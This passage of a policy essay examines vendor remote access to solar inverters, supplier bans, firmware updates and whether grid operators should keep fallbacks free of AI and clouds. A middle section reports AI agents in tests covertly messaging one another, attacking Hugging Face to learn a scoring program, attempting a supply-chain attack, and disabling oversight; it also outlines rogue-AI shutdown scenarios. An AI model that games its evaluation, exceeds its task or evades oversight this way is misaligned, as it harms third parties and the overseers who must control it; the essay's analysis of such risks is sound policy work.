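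These averages cover a whole continent, and the solar industry complains that some countries don't fit them. Jan Krčmář, who heads the Czech Solar Association, told S&P Global that he understood the reasons for the ban but objected to "the how and when". European manufacturers have local offices and service centres in only some countries, and countries also differ in how much EU funding they use. Czech developers might have to change suppliers and redesign projects while the market is already slowing. Krčmář wants the Commission to study the effects country by country and phase in the ban.

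His request is reasonable for projects that already have a design and a supplier. A long delay would be harder to defend, because every inverter installed in the meantime could stay in service for ten years or more.

In 2026, ESMC asked for amendments to the proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, including a ban on connecting new inverters from high-risk suppliers. If lawmakers adopt the ban, the revised Act could reach beyond publicly funded projects.

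### The rules at the example plant

Suppose the inverters at the 200 MW plant come from a Chinese manufacturer, and American companies supply the SCADA software, the cloud and the battery forecast. The table shows how each rule would apply if the plant were located where that rule is in force.

| Rule | Inverter manufacturer | SCADA, cloud and forecasting companies |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | Keeps its access, but the operator can cut it | The same for any that can reach the plant's control systems |
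| Lithuanian law | Loses remote control | No change |
| US restriction on new models | No change | No change |
| EU funding rule | No change, unless the owner wants EU money for new inverters | No change |

CIP-003-9 is the only one of these rules that covers vendors of every nationality, but it may not apply to the inverters. That depends on whether the operator counts them as part of its low-impact control system, and the operator doesn't have to keep a list of what that system includes.

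If the inverters do count, the operator has to be able to tell when the manufacturer has access. The manufacturer always has access, because the inverters send readings to its cloud day and night. A firewall log would show one long connection, and if the traffic is encrypted, the operator couldn't tell a temperature reading from an order to shut down. Tools that look for malicious communications would have trouble too, because an order from the manufacturer's real servers would look normal, as did the commands that wrecked the satellite modems. The operator would learn more from a copy of the manufacturer's command log, if the manufacturer agreed to provide one.

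Cutting the manufacturer's connection is easier, but it runs through the same site router as the operator's. A dispatcher can block the manufacturer's addresses only while the router accepts changes from the control centre. If an intruder has taken over the router, a technician has to go to the site and unplug it, which also cuts off the dispatcher. A separate firewall for the inverters, with its own connection to the control centre, would avoid this.

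The operator also can't be sure that the inverters will keep running after vendor access is cut off unless it has tested this. CIP-003-9 requires a method for disabling vendor access but no evidence that the plant can run afterwards, so an operator could comply for years while being unwilling to use that method.

Rules on remote access also do little about a vendor that influences a plant only through the numbers it supplies. When the forecasting company changed its model overnight, it didn't open a session at the plant, so the operator had nothing to monitor or disconnect.

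### Does the supplier's nationality matter?

The best argument for barring suppliers from particular countries is that the other measures depend on the vendor being honest. Multi-factor authentication keeps strangers out of a manufacturer's portal, but it is useless if a government orders the manufacturer to send a shutdown command. The operator's ability to cut the connection doesn't help much either, because the command could reach a whole fleet in minutes, before anyone noticed. Only removing the access beforehand protects against this. Of the measures described here, Lithuania's law is the only one that does so at plants already in operation.

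Most of the known cases don't involve the threat that a ban on Chinese suppliers is meant to address. Such a ban wouldn't have prevented the attack on Viasat's network or the damage to Hitachi's units at the Polish farms. Deye is Chinese, but the evidence in its case suggests a commercial dispute rather than a government order. Manufacturers elsewhere also have remote access, so a criminal who steals an administrator's password from a European company could shut down its inverters.

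No government is known to have used this access. But a state that had it would have every reason to save it for a war or a serious crisis, so years of normal operation are weak evidence that it would never be used. The possible damage is also larger than in most break-ins, because the biggest manufacturers are Chinese and each can reach a very large fleet of devices.

Krčmář says the question is how Europe can cut emissions quickly and at a reasonable cost without becoming more dependent on specific countries, and he objects to framing it as "Europe against China". If developers all moved from two Chinese manufacturers to two European ones, the risk from a hostile government would be smaller. But they would still share the same degree of dependence on two manufacturers, so a bad update or a stolen password could still disable a large part of the fleet.

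A ban by country and a rule for all vendors therefore protect against different threats, and a regulator can have both. The general rule would have been more useful in the incidents known so far. But it would need to be stricter than CIP-003-9, because cutting off a vendor after an attack has begun is often too late. Regulators could require all remote commands to pass through a controller that the operator owns and that blocks anything outside fixed limits. A manufacturer could still collect readings and request changes, but it couldn't shut down 200 MW on its own.

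### Security fixes without a vendor connection

Blocking a manufacturer's remote access to an inverter also stops it from fixing the inverter's software remotely. If a company has 20 plants and one technician, who needs a day at each to install an update by hand, the last plant gets the fix almost four weeks after the first. A manufacturer with remote access could update all 20 overnight. The delay matters because attackers often study a published fix to find the flaw it closes, which they may then use against plants that haven't been updated.

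The FCC's ordinary rules restrict changes to equipment on its Covered List, so listing the inverters could have stopped manufacturers from patching those already on American roofs. The day the inverters were listed, the agency issued a waiver for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. Mondaq reports that the waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029 and includes updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep a device compatible with other software.

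The FCC had little choice, but the waiver lets foreign manufacturers keep sending firmware to their installed inverters. That channel, which had worried the security agencies, could also carry a harmful update. It is less clear whether the waiver covers an update that adds a new function, such as an AI feature. Stoel Rives notes that the waiver doesn't extend to hardware, so a flaw that only a redesigned communication board could fix might remain.

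In Lithuania, by contrast, the manufacturer may no longer be able to install the fix itself. It could publish the update, and the owner or a local contractor could download it, check its digital signature and install it. This takes longer and costs more, but the delay can limit the damage from a faulty update. If a technician visits one plant a day, a faulty update disables one plant before somebody notices, whereas updating every plant overnight could disable all 20.

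An operator can get much of the benefit of both methods by receiving updates on its own server and installing them in stages. It might update a single inverter, wait a day, and then update a tenth of the plant at a time. If the update were faulty, the example plant would lose about 20 MW instead of 200. For an urgent security fix, the operator could shorten the waits. Staging wouldn't stop code set to activate on a later date, because by then every inverter would have it.

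## Should operators be required to keep a fallback free of AI and vendor clouds?

None of the rules on virtual machines, vendor access or foreign inverters requires the operator of the example plant to show that the plant can run without its vendors. A regulator could add that requirement. The main reason to do so is economic, because a fallback at one plant mostly protects people who don't own the plant.

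### Who pays when many plants fail together

Suppose fifty owners each have a 200 MW solar plant and use the same vendor. Once every 20 years, a bad update stops all fifty plants for a day. Each plant would have sold 1,200 MWh that day at $50 per MWh, so its owner loses $60,000, or an average of $3,000 a year. If a fallback costs $20,000 a year to maintain and test, the owner is better off without one.

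The fallbacks may still be worth buying for the region as a whole. The fifty plants have a combined capacity of 10,000 MW, and losing most of that at midday could cause a blackout. If a blackout costs households and businesses $500 million, fifty fallbacks at $1 million a year each pay for themselves as long as at least one such failure in 25 would otherwise cause a blackout. But an owner who is alone in buying a fallback keeps only 200 MW running, which probably won't prevent the blackout.

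These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often vendors fail. If the bad update came once in 200 years, the chance that it caused a blackout would have to be 40%.

The same gap between private and public costs appears in a perspective by RAND (2026), a US research organisation, which argues that AI's value will depend on how much of the benefit remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and contagion. A regulator could try to close the gap by making vendors pay for the damage they cause, which would encourage them to test updates more carefully. But a company that sells battery forecasts for a few million dollars a year would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a $500 million blackout.

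### When an AI system is the emergency

A more dramatic argument for a fallback concerns an emergency that an AI system causes. It has four steps:

1. An AI system does serious harm outside the computers it is supposed to use, and its developer can't stop it.
2. The authorities decide to cut power to the data centres where it runs.
3. They can't, because the grid's control systems depend on clouds or models that the AI has reached.
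4. A fallback without clouds or AI lets them cut the power anyway.

AI agents have already attacked an outside organisation without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

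Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so many transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. The counts are therefore approximate, but OpenAI had little reason to let outsiders exaggerate the attack.

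Agents in a British government test also went beyond their instructions later that month. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a technical paper by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, a model called Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. It opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to influence the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, but power plants also receive updates through software suppliers.

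Neither account describes an agent that kept running after someone tried to switch it off. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack stopped early on 12 July, though METR doesn't know why. METR also mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which it did not investigate. So there is good evidence that agents can leave a test and attack third parties, but not that a developer has lost the ability to stop them.

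The evidence about AI acting alone to attack industrial equipment comes from simulations. AISI's practice network Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology. AISI first reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. A newer version of the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. A reassuring test result can therefore be out of date one version later. However, AISI's practice networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so its success doesn't show that it could break into a well-run substation.

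In the real attacks known so far, people have used AI as a tool. In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States, with targets including energy, water and chemical plants (NSA, 2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction. An AI that could run a months-long hacking campaign by itself may be only years away if progress continues at its past rate, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026).

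No government is known to have cut power to a data centre to stop an AI, though researchers have considered it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world: nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics; a shutdown of the internet; and software that hunts the AI or competes with it for computers. Vermeer does not analyse local measures such as cutting power to data centres. But he suggests that authorities who knew their targets might cut power to a group of data centres, or to a region, instead of using the pulse. This comparison is weak support for cutting power, since he estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear detonations.

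Finding the right data centres could be difficult. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several at once, as Vox points out. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Large data centres also have batteries and diesel generators, which can keep the AI running for hours or days after the grid operator disconnects them. If a data centre's owner is willing to help, phoning to ask for a shutdown would be quicker.

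The third step, in which grid controls fail at the critical moment, is weak in the United States today because the current CIP standards keep most large control systems out of the cloud and crews can open most breakers by hand. It would become more plausible if NERC's cloud standards took effect and utilities then got rid of their on-site systems and switching crews.

No AI system is known to have disabled a grid's controls, let alone to protect its own power supply. Even if each of the scenario's four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a chance of about 6%, and nobody knows the real probabilities. A regulator shouldn't base a rule for thousands of plants on this argument alone.

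### Switching off the data centres that run the controls

One version of the emergency argument applies even if the AI never reaches the grid. If the authorities shut down 2,000 MW of data centres in one region, the grid suddenly has 2,000 MW more generation than it needs. Automatic controls at power plants respond within seconds, and dispatchers then have to reduce output and keep it down.

If the example plant's SCADA system runs in one of those data centres, its dispatcher loses view and control just as the grid operator phones to ask for less power. If the grid operator instead opens the main breakers of many such plants, the grid could swing from too much generation to too little. A technician with a working local screen could reduce a plant's output smoothly.

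This could happen in northern Virginia, for example. Vermeer cites an estimate that data centres in Loudoun County carried 50 to 70% of internet traffic in 2016. Amazon's cloud region that failed in October 2025 is also in northern Virginia. The estimate is old, but it suggests that much else might stop if a government cut the power there.

An internet shutdown would have a similar effect on the plant. Vermeer lists industrial control systems among the functions that depend on the internet, and warns of massive economic harm if governments shut the internet down without preparing first. He considers doing so by disabling the root servers of the domain name system, which matches names to addresses. Stored copies of the records would keep most services working for a while, but after a day most lookups would probably fail, and cloud-hosted SCADA could fail with them.

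Both measures would do less damage if operators had a tested fallback, so a government could use them sooner. The fallback would be useful even if the AI in question had never interacted with a power plant, and everything it requires would also help in an ordinary cloud outage.

### Is avoiding the cloud riskier?

Some people in the industry think staying out of the cloud is the greater danger. Holmquest and Folkerth, in *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services*, warn that utilities may soon receive end-of-life notices for on-site software, after which vendors provide less support and may stop issuing security patches. (Chris Holmquest works for SERC, another of the regional bodies that oversee NERC's standards.) Some companies had already noticed that important new features appeared only in cloud versions. Cloud services can also save money for utilities short of staff.

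A mandate could therefore force operators to keep software that vendors are abandoning. An unpatched SCADA server kept only for emergencies could become the easiest way for attackers to get into the plant. If every vendor had left the market, the operator could not buy a better server.

This objection is serious for a fallback that duplicates the main system, but much weaker for local controllers with a stored timetable and a few switches, which have less software to patch. Holmquest and Folkerth also criticise rules that keep utilities out of the cloud, whereas a fallback requirement would let an operator use the cloud every day. They wrote before the third quarter of 2024 and gave no figures for how many products had lost support. A mandate might keep some on-site products on sale by guaranteeing them customers, though they would probably pay more.

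Small utilities have the most to gain from a large provider. A water company with one IT employee can't watch its network overnight or install an urgent patch on a holiday, but a cloud provider has people who can. If that employee also has to maintain a fallback control system, both systems may end up less well protected.

The company can keep the provider's protection in normal operation, but the fallback must not create new weaknesses. An emergency account with a factory password could let in the kind of attackers who broke into the Polish wind and solar farms. A sensible rule would require much less of this company than of a large utility. Handwheels on the main valves, a paper list of settings and a crew that has practised using both might be enough.

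### Cost, neglect and the limits of simple rules

People neglect equipment they rarely use. Legally requiring operators to own a fallback could make this worse, because some companies would buy the cheapest device that satisfied the auditor and never switch it on again. Requiring them to demonstrate the fallback would prevent that, but a mistake during a demonstration could cut off customers during normal operation, and the emergency it prepares for may never come.

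The cost would depend mostly on how much operators had to build. FERC expects its next rules for low-impact systems to affect 1,673 companies. If each spent $10,000 a year on a test, the total would be about $17 million a year. But a company that failed might have to spend far more on new controllers, local accounts or staff. It makes sense to begin with tests on mild days and lenient pass marks, and to let operators fix faults that are cheap to repair, such as a missing password, before asking them to buy anything.

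Another objection, which will probably get stronger with time, is that a grid with a million home batteries may need forecasts and calculations that no fixed timetable can replace. If regulators require that people be able to run the grid using simple rules, they could prevent it from using those batteries well, which would cost customers money every day.

A fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the normal system, though. It could charge the batteries at noon, discharge them at six and waste some energy for a week. If a grid couldn't run that way for a week, its operators need to know before the model fails. The requirement would still limit how much a grid could depend on AI, so a regulator should say so openly and set the fallback's target well below normal performance.

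### What lawmakers have proposed

The closest thing to a mandate was in the original wording of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator D. Zolnikov mainly to restrict regulation of computing. That wording applied to critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by an AI system. Whoever deployed the system had to be able to disable its control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Each year, they also had to review and test a policy that included a fallback for continuing operations without the AI.

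The Montana Legislature removed both duties before passing the act. The law now requires the deployer only to write a "reasonable" risk management policy after putting the AI into service, and the policy must consider a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this requirement. The act does not require any testing or the ability to switch the AI off.

The law also covers less AI than the original bill would have. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. It excludes AI used for narrow procedural tasks or for preparatory work on such decisions. The vendor's battery forecast at the example plant could easily count as preparatory, even though it affects the evening's supply.

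The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the duty on AI companies instead of utilities. CISA would require companies to be able to stop their largest models and cut off users. The law would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a model in the previous year, and to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. The government could order a shutdown after certain serious incidents, and a company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

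The bill would make a fallback more important for utilities without requiring them to have one. If a control room assistant relies on one of these models, a shutdown order would stop the assistant too. The AI company would have to notify its users only "to the extent practicable". CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether the order should include a move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But a power plant can move to a backup system only if its operator has one. The vendor's forecasting model at the example plant would probably be too small for the bill to cover.

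Incidents during structured testing don't count under the bill. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but hit a company that wasn't part of it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it counts. In announcing the bill, Rep. Lieu's office quotes a supporter who cites models that tried to disable their own oversight in controlled testing. That behaviour alone wouldn't trigger a shutdown order.

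British MPs have proposed two relevant changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), tabled by the Labour MP Alex Sobel with supporters from several parties, would allow the government to be given powers to order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Data centres would need shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular exercises. This avoids the problem of the diesel generators, because staff inside the building would carry out the shutdown. The proposal places no duty on power companies whose control systems run in the building.

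The other amendment comes closer to requiring operators to test a fallback. It appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on 16 June, and would require operators of essential services and their critical suppliers to test their systems regularly, record the results and show them to the regulator on request. But each organisation would decide how often to test based on its own view of the risks, and could comply without ever disconnecting a vendor.

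None of these measures requires a grid or water operator to keep a fallback free of AI, and no such law appears to be in force elsewhere.

### Three possible rules

A regulator could ban AI from certain functions, require operators to pass a disconnection test, or give them a contractual right to turn AI off. An inspector could verify different things under each rule.

| Rule | What an inspector could verify | How a plant could comply and still fail |
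|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI in named functions | The control logic, if it is readable, or otherwise the vendor's declaration | Fixed logic acts on a bad number from a model elsewhere, or stops without the cloud |
| Duty to pass a disconnection test | What kept running, for how long and with which staff | The real outage lasts longer, or a later update changes the equipment |
| Contractual right to disable AI | The clause, and the off switch if someone uses it | Nobody has kept the old method working |

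A ban on AI works best for a short list of functions, such as emergency shutdown and the relays that trip a breaker. An inspector can read a ladder-logic program and check that the controller is running the same version. If the device is closed, the inspector may have to trust the vendor, because a small trained model can look like any other part of the firmware. The regulator would also have to decide which statistical methods count as machine learning, and vendors would have a reason to describe their products as something else.

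For broader functions, a ban on AI soon covers too little or too much. At the example plant, a ban on AI in battery control might not affect the vendor's forecast, because the model only supplies a number to a fixed rule. A ban that covered every such number could also exclude some weather forecasts, which now come from machine-learned models. If it extended to security software, it could remove tools like the one that stopped the data-destroying attack at the larger Polish heat and power plant.

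In a disconnection test, the operator cuts the agreed outside services and switches off any AI on site, and the inspector measures whether the plant still meets its target. The inspector doesn't need to know how any of the software works. At the example plant, the test would have revealed that the local screen needed the cloud login service, which no contract or list of AI products would have shown.

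Operators could still make the test too easy by choosing a quiet day and bringing in extra engineers. The inspector could prevent this by giving a week's notice and allowing only the normal shift, unless the weather or the state of the grid made the test dangerous. The inspector would also need to check when licences and certificates expire, which a one-day test can't reveal. The operator should repeat the test after major changes to the equipment. Changes to the vendor's servers matter less, because they can't break a fallback that doesn't use those servers.

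Requiring a contractual right to disable AI is the cheapest of these rules, and an inspector could check for it in an afternoon. A small utility may be unable to negotiate this right, but a regulator could require every vendor to offer it. The right would be of little use if the off switch were on the vendor's own server, or if the operator had let its old timetable go out of date. An inspector would discover these problems by asking the operator to use the switch, but that would already be part of a disconnection test.

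The test is therefore the best basis for a requirement. The contractual right should support it, because an operator can't safely run the test if its vendor treats disconnection as a breach of contract. A ban could cover emergency shutdown and a few protective functions, where operators have little to gain from AI and a wrong decision could injure someone.

The pass mark should depend on how much generating capacity could fail at once. A 10 MW plant might only have to stop safely. A company with many plants, or a group of companies that all depend on one vendor, should be able to keep delivering some power. To apply this standard, the regulator would need vendors and cloud providers to report how many megawatts rely on each service, because no single plant owner can see the total.

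For the first year or two, the regulator could collect results without penalizing plants and publish them without naming any. Nobody knows whether a tenth of plants would fail or most of them, and a reasonable deadline depends on the answer.
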